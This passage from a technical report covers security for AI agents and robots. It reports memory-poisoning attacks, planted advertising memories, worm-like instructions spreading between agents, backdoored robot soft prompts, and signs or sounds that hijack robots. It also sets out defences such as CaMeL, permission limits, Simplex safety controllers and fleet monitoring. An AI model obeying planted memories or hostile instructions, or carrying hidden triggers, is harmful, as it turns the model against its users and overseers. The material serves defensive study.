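Multiplying the two columns would not give the overall risk, because the first comes from models that managed their own memory and the second from a setup in which a separate program chose the memories. When a separate program managed memory throughout, the whole attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related requests, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. Sonnet 4.6 did well mainly by not saving the false memory, but when the memory was present, the model acted on it more than half the time.

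The researchers also tried 25 attacks that had already worked in the laboratory on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases and Kimi in 22. Because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded, these figures don't measure how often a new attempt would work, but they do show that the weakness was present in products people were using.

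The design of the memory system also affects how often these attacks succeed. Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems with an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna. They placed one hostile passage in the result of one tool call, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. Depending on the system, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs. After another model had tuned the passage's wording to each system, the range rose to 30% to 71%.

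In all five systems, the tuned wording worked more often in later tasks than in the session where the agent first read the passage. In Letta, for example, the agent obeyed in 26% of first sessions and 46% of later tasks. A test or monitor that covers only the first session would therefore underestimate the danger.

The agent also copied planted notes, for example by recording what it had done. In 37% to 63% of the later sessions in which it retrieved hostile text, that text included a copy it had made after the first session. An owner who deletes only the original note may leave those copies behind.

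A full memory offers some protection. In another test, the researchers first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations, so the planted note was one among many genuine ones. The agent then obeyed it in at most about 5% of later tasks, and never with Letta. But with Memora, the worst system, 45% of runs included at least one task in which the agent obeyed the note.

### Companies that planted recommendations

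Researchers wrote all the attacks described above, but Microsoft (2026) reported real attempts in February, by companies trying to plant advertising in assistants' memories. Many websites now have a button that offers an AI summary of the page. On some, the button opened the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

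Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such prompts in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. All were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and one sold security products. Free tools for adding these buttons were already available, and promoters marketed them as a way to appear more often in AI answers.

Microsoft counted attempts and did not establish how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or whether anyone bought something as a result. It said that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in its own Copilot. The count of 50 also covers only links that Microsoft saw in email, so it is not an estimate of the total.

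If such an attempt succeeded, it would be a mild form of silent repurposing, because the assistant would keep answering questions while slightly favouring an advertiser. It would be hard to block by teaching the model to distrust web pages, because the request arrives where the user normally types and the model has good reason to treat it as the user's own. The assistant's software could help by waiting until the user has read text from a link before submitting it. Users can also review their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise.

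### Instructions passed between agents

Agents increasingly read messages from other agents, so a hijacked agent can send hostile instructions to others. In 2024 researchers built a laboratory "worm" for AI email assistants, a message that made each assistant copy it into its own replies.

Whether such a message spreads depends on how many agents each victim reaches and how often they obey. If a hijacked agent writes to 10 others and each has a 5% chance of obeying and passing the message on, it produces 0.5 new victims on average, and the message eventually dies out. If it writes to 50, it produces 2.5, and the number of victims grows. An instruction could therefore spread through a company whose agents all write to one another, even if each agent usually ignores it.

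OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether agents follow instructions in messages they read. An agent with a browsing task could find a simulated message board, where posts encouraged it to reveal private information, promise favours or approve access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never did the harmful things the test looked for.

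OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates do not represent everyday use. The test also leaves out agents working for the same user, which OpenAI had seen communicating in internal testing. Those agents may have more reason to trust one another than strangers on a message board do, and an attacker who hijacks one would benefit from that trust.

### The IROS knife test used altered software

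In October 2026 the press covered a robot that attacked a toy hand with a toy knife after receiving a single word. Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, presented it as a warning about humanoids, but the robot was an arm on a wheeled Segway base. The story was based on *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), which its researchers presented at the robotics conference IROS.

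This attack used altered software, so it belongs with the backdoored models described earlier. The robot sent its tasks to a language model on a server. The researchers left that model unchanged and altered the soft prompt, a small set of learned numbers that the robot adds to each request to adapt the general model to its own job. The simulated attacker either supplied poisoned training data for these numbers or had access to their training. The interface carried only the trigger, a word in the task description.

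In planning tests on seven fairly small language models, the trigger produced the harmful plan 97% to 100% of the time. Without the trigger, the altered systems behaved safely in more than 99% of cases. These rates are for written plans only. The paper also demonstrates that a physical robot arm could carry out such a plan, but gives no success rate for it.

A maker that signs and measures only the large model would miss this change. The soft prompt needs its own entry in the update manifest, even though it is much smaller than the model.

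### Robots that take orders from sounds and signs

According to Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, a team called BT6 made a Unitree Go2 robot behave aggressively in a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. The team used only the robot's interface, attacking through its standard camera and microphone without changing its firmware or stealing a password. The robot used Google's Gemini Robotics-ER models, versions 1.6 and 2.0.

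In one experiment, the team spoke near the robot and compared its behaviour before, during and after the hostile phrases. In another, the robot read a printed code containing an instruction to run up to a person and jump. The team described three kinds of failure:

- The robot moves in a way that contradicts its task or its safety rules.
- The attacker's words replace the operator as the source of commands.
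- The robot ignores, delays or reinterprets the operator's later commands because of what it heard or saw before.

The third is the most serious for an owner, who may be unable to stop the robot by voice. Antipov gives no success rates, so we know that the attack can work but not how often. BT6 also found ordinary flaws in the Go2's firmware and wireless updates, but the camera and microphone attacks worked without them.

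Spoken input can also lead to a lasting change. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, the December 2025 Chaos Computer Club talk on Unitree's robots mentioned earlier, the presenters used a single spoken or typed sentence to get past the onboard agent's restrictions and then gain full control of the robot's computer. An intruder with that control can alter the stored software, so the hijack can continue after the intruder leaves.

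UC Santa Cruz (2026) described what it called the first academic study of misleading text placed in a robot's surroundings. Researchers led by Alvaro Cardenas and Cihang Xie designed signs that an AI system would read as instructions. Their highest success rates were 95.5% for a drone tracking an object, 81.8% for a driving system and 68.1% for a drone choosing where to land. An attacker who can test signs on the same model beforehand would have a large advantage over one who has to guess.

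Some attacks exploit a robot's caution. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) inserted very short phrases that sounded like safety warnings into a robot's audio. The robot then stopped or interrupted its work, as it should for a real warning. They tested four models with seven defences that changed only the model's instructions, and found that suppressing the attack involved a trade-off. A robot that learns to ignore shouts from strangers may also ignore a stranger warning it that a child is behind it.

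Robot tests still vary widely in how much they can establish. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) ran each type of sensor attack 100 times on each of five language models. Conference demonstrations usually lack such repetition.

### Training models to rank their sources

One defence is to train the model to rank the sources of its instructions. The model developer's rules usually come first, then those of the company that built the agent, then the user's requests. Text from tools, documents and web pages comes last and should count only as information. Training uses many examples in which these sources conflict and rewards the model for following the higher-ranked one.

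OpenAI generates many of the hostile examples with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. It trains the defending model to resist these attacks while completing legitimate tasks, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking rules. It failed on 3.77% of the indirect attacks, which came through material such as emails and web pages.

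The table shows how much the results depend on the test. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra figures in September 2026. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 from Anthropic's system cards.

| Test of indirect attacks | Model | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacks, average | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's collected attacks, within 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
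| | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Browser agent, per attempt | Opus 4.8, no extra safeguards | 31.5% |
| | Opus 4.8, with safeguards | 0.5% |
| Agent operating a computer screen, within 200 attempts | Opus 4.6, no extra safeguards | 78.6% |
| | Opus 4.6, with safeguards | 57.1% |

Gray Swan is an outside testing company, and its 1,810 attacks came from public competitions. Its result is probably a better guide to how Astra would fare against a determined attacker than the 0.21%, because OpenAI had trained Astra against its own automated attacker. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures aren't comparable because the tasks and attacks differ. Each company's newer models generally do better than its older ones. Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of indirect attacks.

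How often hidden instructions succeed also depends heavily on the task. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but often failed when it operated a screen. An owner should therefore look for a test that resembles the agent's actual work.

Fixed tests can make a defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can study the defence and try again. In October 2025, researchers from several AI companies and universities attacked 12 published defences in this way, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For many of these defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero.

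Pulipaka and colleagues did the same with defences for memory. They added a warning to the model's instructions not to save memories because a document asked for it, then used an automated method to improve the warning. Finally, they let the attacking model adapt to the improved version. These are the rates at which four of the six models saved false memories meant to change their conversation:

| Model | No defence | Simple warning | Improved warning | Improved warning, adapted attack |
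|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% | 6.2% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The warnings reduced usefulness only slightly, since the models still saved memories when users directly asked them to. But a company that tested the improved warning on Kimi against only the original attack would have overestimated its effectiveness tenfold.

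### What a 1% success rate means over many attempts

Suppose each hostile email independently has a 1% chance of hijacking an agent. The chance that 100 emails all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of at least one success. Reducing the success rate per email to 0.1% lowers this to about 10%, but the attacker can get back to 63% by sending 1,000 emails, which costs almost nothing.

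Real attempts are not independent. On the computer-screen test, a single attack on Opus 4.6 without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries, but reaching that level took 200. This is probably because some tasks are easy to attack and others resist nearly every attack, so repeated attempts on a resistant task gain little.

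This helps the owner of one agent but is bad for the operator of a fleet, because machines that run the same model tend to have the same weak points. An attacker who finds one by testing a single robot can expect to exploit it in many others, so the operator can't assume that each robot will resist an attack independently.

### Separating the plan from the data

A stricter defence accepts that the model will sometimes believe a hostile sentence and limits what can follow. The best-known design is CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It divides the agent's work between two models and an ordinary program. If a worker asks the agent to forward a printing firm's latest invoice to the company's accountant, CaMeL works roughly like this:

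1. A planning model reads only the worker's request and writes a short program. The program finds the firm's latest email, extracts the invoice, looks up the accountant's address and sends the message.
2. A second model reads the email and extracts the invoice. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything, whatever the email says.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and with who may see it.
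4. Before each action, the interpreter checks these labels against fixed rules. One rule might allow invoices to go only to addresses from the company's own address book.

A sentence hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model finished the program without seeing that sentence. If the sentence causes the second model to return a false address, the rule in step 4 blocks the message. These protections don't depend on the model detecting the attack, so rewording the sentence doesn't help the attacker.

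CaMeL can't ensure the data is true. A hostile email can still make the second model misstate the amount on the invoice or write a misleading summary. Someone also has to write the rules, and rules that are too loose allow the attack.

CaMeL made agents moderately less useful in the researchers' tests. Agents with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of office, travel and banking jobs, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without it. They also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes them slower and more expensive. The hardest tasks for this design are those whose steps depend on something the agent has yet to read. If a worker asks the agent to deal with everything in a colleague's email, for example, the planning model can't write the steps in advance.

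Persistent memory could undo CaMeL's protection. In the systems that Yang and colleagues tested, the software adds retrieved notes to the user's request before the model starts work. If CaMeL received requests this way, a poisoned note would reach the planning model directly. To prevent this, the software would have to treat memories as data and label each one with its source.

Robots are even harder to protect, because they must keep adjusting their movements to what they see. A planner could fix the goal, such as taking a pallet to bay 6, and use camera input only to choose the route. A sign could then delay the robot or lengthen its route, but couldn't change its destination. This would suit a warehouse carrier better than a household robot that must respond to whatever people ask.

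### Limiting permissions and approving memories

A simpler approach is to avoid giving one agent a dangerous combination of abilities. The programmer Simon Willison has warned about agents that can read private data, take in untrusted content and send information out. A hostile web page can make an agent with all three abilities steal the data. In October 2025 Meta proposed a similar "Rule of Two", under which an agent may work unsupervised if it does no more than two of three things: handle untrusted input, reach sensitive data or systems, and change things or communicate with the outside. If it needs to do all three, a person should approve its actions.

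One agent could therefore research suppliers on the web without access to company files, while another could read the files but not the web. However, some of the most useful agents need all these capabilities at once. An email assistant reads messages from strangers, sees private correspondence and sends replies, so under this rule its user would have to approve many of the replies.

Memory can also defeat this rule if the limits apply only within one session. An agent might read a hostile page on Monday with no access to private data, then handle payroll on Tuesday with no access to the web. Each session looks safe on its own, but a note saved on Monday can carry the attacker's instruction into Tuesday's session. The agent's software should treat any session that loads such a note as one with untrusted input.

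Software can keep hostile notes out of an agent's memory by asking the user to approve each lasting note before saving it. It shows the user the note's exact text and the document it came from. In the invoice example, the worker would see a preference they never expressed, taken from a supplier's brochure. However, a separate memory program often saves notes after the conversation, when nobody is there to approve them. That program could hold the notes until the user returns.

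People who have to approve 30 notes a day will soon approve them without reading. It might be better to ask only about notes that affect payments, recipients, passwords or permissions, and to save something like a preference for short answers automatically. Notes about which sources to trust, like those that companies tried to plant, would fall somewhere in between.

OpenAI's tests suggest that asking the user for approval adds little when the model is already careful. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended harmful outcome in 18.8% of cases, which fell to 8.0% with a policy that told it when to ask the user first. For GPT-6 Astra, the same policy reduced the rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%. These tests covered mistakes in general, not just injection. The policy is also an instruction to the model, so a hijacked model might ignore it. A separate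 program that blocks the action until the user approves would be safer.

Automatic detection can reduce the number of questions. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a small classifier trained on as few as 125 documents could usually tell poisoned documents from clean ones by examining a model's internal activity. Like Microsoft's backdoor scanner, the classifier needs access to the model's weights. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

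### Better models or stricter design

People who trust in better models can point to rapid progress. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in the same year, the success rate of Gray Swan's attacks fell by more than two-thirds. A better model also needs no rules from the owner, can handle tasks that nobody can plan in advance, and may detect a misleading summary that CaMeL would pass on. Users will also switch off strict designs that make an agent slow or annoying.

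Supporters of stricter design reply that some attacks still succeed even as the failure rate falls. Nobody would accept an update check that installed hostile firmware 0.2% of the time, and attackers can choose methods that the tests missed. Supporters can also point out that test results are weak evidence of how a model will handle attacks invented later, while a rule against payments to unknown accounts blocks such payments whatever the method of attack.

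In memory experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.5 saved nearly every false memory in a setup like ChatGPT's but fewer in setups like those of Claude and Gemini, so the surrounding software clearly mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed fairly resistant to memories that would change its actions even in the more permissive setups, which suggests that its training mattered too.

The right balance between better models and fixed rules depends mostly on whether the owner can undo a mistake. A better model may be enough protection for an assistant that drafts text for its user to read. But paying a bill, deleting records or opening a door should have to pass a fixed rule enforced outside the model, because an attacker may need only one success in a thousand attempts. The owner loses some convenience, but only on a small share of the agent's actions.

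The case for limits enforced outside the model is stronger for robots. Feng and colleagues note that an instruction with no harmful words can still cause a dangerous movement, and that text filters don't check whether a movement is physically safe. They recommend checking each proposed action against the robot's surroundings and mechanical limits, and adding hardware safeguards that can block it. Limits on force and speed apply whether the bad command came from a sign placed by a stranger, a poisoned memory or the model's own mistake.

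## Physical limits enforced outside the AI's software

A speed limit protects people from a hijacked robot only if the hijacker can't raise it. If the limit is a setting on the robot's main computer, whoever takes over that computer can change it. Makers of industrial robots therefore put the most important limits in a separate safety controller, which runs a short program that engineers can test thoroughly.

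### What a safety controller can limit

- An emergency stop halts the robot when someone presses a button or a sensor detects danger. A Category 0 stop cuts the motors' power at once. In a Category 1 stop, the robot brakes under power and loses power only when it is standing still.
- Speed and force limits cap how fast the robot moves and how hard it pushes.
- Keep-out zones are places the robot may not enter, such as the edge of a loading dock, or an area around the robot that has to stay clear of people.
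- Command checks compare each order with the limits before it reaches the motors. If the main computer asks for 3 metres per second and the limit is 1.5, the safety controller can reduce the speed or stop the robot.

An emergency stop button helps only if someone notices a problem, which is unlikely when a system has been silently repurposed. The other limits work all the time. The stop also needs protection, because an attacker can use it to disrupt work, as on the Vision 60 with its open control panel.

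### The Simplex design

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, lets engineers use a powerful controller that they can't prove safe. It was a response to bugs in complicated software. Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012), in *S3A*, applied it to malware after the Stuxnet worm had sabotaged industrial motors while showing their operators normal readings. In a robot, it could work like this:

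1. An untrusted controller, such as an AI model and the computer it runs on, proposes the next movement. It does nearly all the driving.
2. A trusted controller has one simple job, such as braking to a standstill. Engineers have tested it thoroughly or proved mathematically that it works.
3. A monitor measures the robot's position and speed many times a second and calculates where the proposed movement would lead.
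4. Under the switching rule, the proposed movement goes to the motors only if the trusted controller could still bring the robot to safety afterwards. Otherwise, the trusted controller takes over.

The design works only if the monitor acts while the robot can still reach a safe state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the trusted controller can keep the machine safe from then on. A robot moving at 2 metres per second towards a wall 10 centimetres away is no longer in a recoverable state, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. Engineers therefore often switch to the trusted controller slightly early, leaving a margin for the most that could change before the next check.

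*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies the idea to self-driving vehicles. The monitor calculates every position the car could reach within a short time. If any of them overlaps an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach, the safety controller takes over. Choosing the switching rule is still the hard part, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). The rule has to prevent crashes without repeatedly stopping the robot for no reason.

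The trusted parts must also be protected from the attacker. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the untrusted controller. Early versions ran everything on one computer, so an attacker who took over its operating system could have switched off the monitor.

Mohan and colleagues put the monitor and trusted controller on a separate chip and tested the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps balanced upright. The chip also timed the main program, because malicious code takes time to run, and could detect differences as small as 0.6 microseconds. The researchers assumed that engineers rarely update such systems and never do so remotely. Robot makers can safely update the untrusted controller often or remotely if they adjust the timing check to match. But if they also send new safety limits wirelessly, whoever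 controls the update channel can get around the monitor.

### Speed and stopping distance

For a warehouse robot, the safe state is usually standing still, so its state is recoverable if it has enough room to stop. A robot that travels at speed v, takes time t to react and brakes with deceleration a needs a stopping distance of

d = v × t + v² / (2a).

Suppose the reaction takes 0.2 seconds. The robot loses 2 metres per second of speed every second when it brakes empty, but only 1 with a heavy pallet:

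| Speed | Stopping distance, empty | Stopping distance, loaded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 metres per second | 0.16 metres | 0.23 metres |
| 1 metre per second | 0.45 metres | 0.70 metres |
| 2 metres per second | 1.40 metres | 2.40 metres |

When the robot is travelling at 2 metres per second, the monitor has to act at least 1.4 metres before an obstacle. If it acts only 1 metre before, the empty robot hits the obstacle at about 1.3 metres per second, even with perfectly working brakes. A hijacker could also make the robot speed up during the reaction time. If the robot can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, the stopping distance rises to about 1.6 metres. A person walking towards the robot would cover roughly another 2 metres before it stopped.

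The monitor needs measurements that the hijacker can't falsify. If the monitor gets the load's weight from the main computer, a hijacker can report a full pallet as an empty one. The monitor then starts braking 1.4 metres from an obstacle instead of 2.4, and the robot hits it at 1.4 metres per second. To prevent this, the monitor needs its own weight sensor or must always assume the heaviest load.

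Feng and colleagues suggest using the response time of hardware safety interlocks as one measure of how controllable a robot is. In this example, halving the reaction time would shorten the stopping distance by 20 centimetres at the highest speed. Halving the speed would shorten it by almost a metre, because the braking part grows with the square of the speed.

### The Triton attack on safety controllers

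In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to take over the safety controllers at a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. These controllers monitor the plant and shut it down if conditions become dangerous, and Triton could reprogram them. A US indictment, summarised in the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, alleges that Triton was meant to let the refinery run unsafely while appearing normal. The indictment charges an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute, and the charges have not been proved in court.

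The attack failed because the attackers made a mistake. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), bugs in Triton caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant shut down safely. The indictment lists two emergency shutdowns. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the refinery called in security specialists only after repeated failures. Andrew Kling of Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, said in Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* (2018) that the malware would probably have gone unnoticed if the plant had kept running.

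At first, Schneider Electric blamed the refinery's security practices and said that Triton did not use any inherent vulnerability in its devices. Investigators did find a flaw in the controllers' firmware, which the company fixed in June 2018. But the poor practices were real too, and several barriers failed together:

| Barrier | What happened, or would have happened |
|---|---|
| Separate network | Failed: the attackers could reach the safety system through the company's other networks |
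| Physical key that blocks reprogramming | Not in use: someone had left it in the "program" position |
| Separate controller | Failed: the attackers could change its software once they reached it |
| The controllers' own fault checks | Worked, but only because Triton had bugs |
| Relief valves, barriers, distance and relay circuits | Would have remained, wherever the plant had them |

A relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes its spring, and no network message can change the spring. Jeffries and colleagues recommend mechanical protection like this and safety circuits built from relays (electrically operated switches), which are harder to attack than programmable controllers. The controllers' key switch is less dependable than it looks, because an attacker could get around it through the network module. Dragos' *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* describes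 later flaws in that module that could be exploited to disrupt the system or prepare a later attack, even with the key in the "run" position.

The MiR100's safety controller, like the refinery's, was a separate device that an intruder could reprogram over the network. The FBI advises plants to put safety systems on isolated networks, lock up the controllers, show an alarm whenever a key is in the "program" position, and use gateways that let data out but not in. A robot's safety controller could similarly report to the main computer but accept new limits only through a cable, with a key turned. Technicians would then have to visit every robot to change a limit, which is a reason to keep the controller's program simple enough that it rarely needs changing.

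Some robot parts impose physical limits that would remain even if an attacker reprogrammed every chip in the robot. A small motor can't push hard, low gearing limits the top speed, and some brakes have springs that close them when the power fails.

### What industrial robot standards require

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robot arms, received a major revision in 2025. It now requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with a few in 2011, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The new version limits the force and pressure of contact with people. According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety company, it distinguishes between clamping a hand, which the person can't pull away, and pushing an arm aside. Warehouse robots usually come under a different standard, ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks, according to Robotics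 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety*.

ISO 10218 typically requires the functions that guard against the highest risks to reach Performance Level d (Prather and Keller, 2025, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*). This level allows a dangerous failure, meaning that the protection would not work when needed, between once every 10 million hours and once every million hours. Such a failure doesn't always lead to an accident. In a fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 5,000 hours a year, one such function would have between 0.5 and 5 dangerous failures a year across the fleet.

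These rates describe faults such as a worn-out switch, not failures caused by an attacker, who can choose the moment and trigger them in every robot at once. The 2025 revision therefore added cybersecurity requirements, but the US standards body ANSI notes that they apply only as far as cybersecurity affects the robot's safety.

### Why cutting the power can make a humanoid fall

An emergency stop that cuts power to a walking humanoid could injure the person it is supposed to protect, because the robot falls over instead of standing still as a warehouse carrier would. The average humanoid in the study by Prather and Keller, written for an engineering study group, is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms. If its centre of mass drops 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 450 joules, as much energy as the robot would have when running at 13 kilometres an hour.

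In Simplex terms, the trusted controller must now keep the robot balanced while it stops, kneels or sits down, rather than just brake. This requires sensors, a model of the robot's body and rapid planning, which make the controller much harder to verify. Its success also depends on the floor, the load and the robot's posture, so a failure rate per hour is a poor measure of its reliability. Prather and Keller found no standard tests for balance as a safety function.

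One option is to confirm before each movement that the robot can reach a safe state afterwards. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes designs that can return at any time to the last trajectory found to be safe, without needing a verified backup controller. A humanoid, for example, could accept a new step only if it had already calculated how to kneel safely afterwards. The computer that checks and carries out this plan would still have to be out of a hijacker's reach.

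Nathan Bivans of FORT Robotics, which sells robot safety systems, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that safety systems need more information about the robot's situation. He proposes connecting them to a site-wide controller and making safety "a networked utility". This could prevent many dangerous stops, but it would also give attackers a network route to the safety system, which the refinery should have avoided. A reasonable compromise would let the network tighten a robot's limits but never loosen them beyond a fixed maximum.

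ISO is writing a separate standard for robots that need active control to stay upright. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. In June 2026 the text was still a committee draft. The standard will cover only industrial workplaces that restrict public access, not homes.

China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on April 1, 2027. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports a recommended top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. The standards also call for humanoids to be able to walk at 1 metre per second or more on flat ground, so they need an enforced speed limit near people. If only the main software enforces that limit, a hijacker can remove it. Even a slow humanoid can fall on someone, so people should also stay farther away than the robot is tall, unless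 its work requires contact.

### Harm within the physical limits

Physical limits work by restricting movement, and a hijacked robot can do a lot of harm while moving normally:

| What the robot does | Why it passes the physical checks | What else could stop or reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Sends camera images to a stranger | It doesn't need to move | A separate firewall, or a camera shutter that the main computer can't open |
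| Takes medicine to the wrong ward | It is allowed on both wards | A drawer that opens only with the right nurse's badge |
| Parks in front of a fire exit | It is standing still | A separate rule against stopping there |
| Welds slightly beside the seam | Its speed and force are normal | An independent inspection of the product |

Physical limits are poorly suited to preventing a hijacked robot from blocking a fire exit, because most safety controllers treat standing still as the safe state. A hijacker who kept triggering the stop could block a corridor without breaking any limit.

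The other measures in the table help only if their information comes from a source the attacker doesn't control. The medicine drawer, for example, needs a record of which nurse should open it. If that record comes from a fleet manager that the attacker has taken over, the drawer will open for the wrong person. A hospital could instead take the record from its pharmacy system, which the robot can't change.

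### Limits on software agents

The services a software agent uses can limit it from outside, much as brakes limit a robot. Training the model to resist hostile instructions makes a hijack less likely, and these limits restrict what the agent can do if it is hijacked anyway.

Suppose an office agent buys supplies with a company card. If the bank refuses any purchase above $200 but sets no daily limit, a hijacked agent can spend $20,000 in 100 purchases. If the bank also limits spending to $500 a day and someone checks the account weekly, the agent can spend at most $3,500 between checks. The maximum loss is the daily limit multiplied by the number of days between checks. Similarly, a robot's speed multiplied by its reaction time gives the distance it covers before it brakes.

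Permissions can work the same way. A database can let the agent's account add records but not delete them, and a mail server can block the agent's messages to addresses outside the company. The bank, database or mail server has to enforce the rule itself, and the agent's login must not be able to change it. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over the agent can remove the limit, just as an attacker can reprogram a safety controller whose key was left in the "program" position.

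Here too, it is important to act while the system can still get to a safe state. A bank that holds large payments for a day gives the owner time to cancel them, and a backup that the agent can't reach lets the owner restore deleted files. Nobody can take back a leaked password or customer list, so the check on outgoing data has to happen before the agent sends it.

A limit on one account doesn't stop an agent that finds a login for another, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face breach. The company also needs a shared limit across all its agents, because one hidden instruction could hijack them all. Fifty agents limited to $500 a day each could then spend $25,000 a day.

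A hijacked agent could still stay within every limit while always buying from the attacker's shop at slightly inflated prices. The purchases would look ordinary to the bank, and the owner would have to compare prices to notice.

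## Detecting a hostile change and repairing a fleet

A fleet operator has more to compare than the owner of a single agent, because robots of the same model doing the same work should behave much alike. After finding a hostile change, the operator has to restore trusted software on every machine, including any that no longer respond.

### How an operator could notice a silent change

With attestation, each robot sends a signed report of the software it loaded, and the operator can keep these reports and compare them over time. If a robot reported the approved driving program on Monday and an unknown one on Tuesday, with no release in between, it should stop work until someone has examined it. The reports also show roughly when the change happened, which helps the operator choose a clean backup. A careful attacker can keep the reports looking normal by changing a program only in memory, or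 by changing data that the reports don't cover.

Custom software makes the records harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues point out that when owners choose their own modules, checking each module separately isn't enough, because one that the others depend on may be missing.

Comparing robots with one another can reveal changes that attestation misses. Suppose 500 robots each send about 200 megabytes of data a day, with a standard deviation of 20 megabytes. A robot that also sends 100 megabytes of camera images to an attacker is five standard deviations above the average and stands out on the first day. An attacker who takes only 10 megabytes a day stays within the normal variation. But over 30 days the daily ups and downs partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of a robot's average falls to 20/√30, or about 3.7 megabytes. The extra 10 megabytes is then about 2.7 standard deviations.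 One or two of the 500 robots would reach that level by chance each month, so the operator would have to investigate them too to find the hijacked one.

If an attacker changes every robot in the same way, no robot stands out from the rest. The operator then has to compare the fleet's current behavior with its past behavior. An attacker can make that harder by acting on the day of a genuine update, when some change is normal.

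Operators can also run behaviour tests, giving every robot the same tasks each week and comparing the results with earlier ones. These tests miss a backdoor that stays inactive until triggered, unless they happen to include its trigger. Software can also recognise a test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and fully cleaned their exhaust only while the test lasted. US regulators made this public in 2015, after researchers had measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. A warehouse operator could similarly test a robot during its normal work by adding test parcels at random times.

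Logs are useful only if an intruder can't rewrite them. A robot should send each entry immediately to a server that accepts new entries but doesn't let the robot change old ones. An intruder then can't erase the record of the break-in, but can send false entries afterwards. Other equipment can provide a check that doesn't depend on the robot's log. A Wi-Fi router can count the data the robot sends, and a lift can record the floors it visits. A careful attacker would therefore send stolen data in small amounts and keep the robot on its usual routes.

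### Releasing an update in stages

In a staged release, the operator first installs an update on a small part of the fleet and waits for problems. If a share p of robots shows a fault each day, independently of one another, the chance that a trial of n robots reveals it within d days is

1 − (1 − p)^(n × d).

For a fault that shows itself in 2% of robots a day, 100 robots have a 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, chance of revealing it on the first day. Rarer faults need a larger or longer trial:

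| Robots that show the fault each day | 100 robots, 1 day | 100 robots, 7 days | 1,000 robots, 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 7% | 50% |
| None until a trigger appears | 0% | 0% | 0% |

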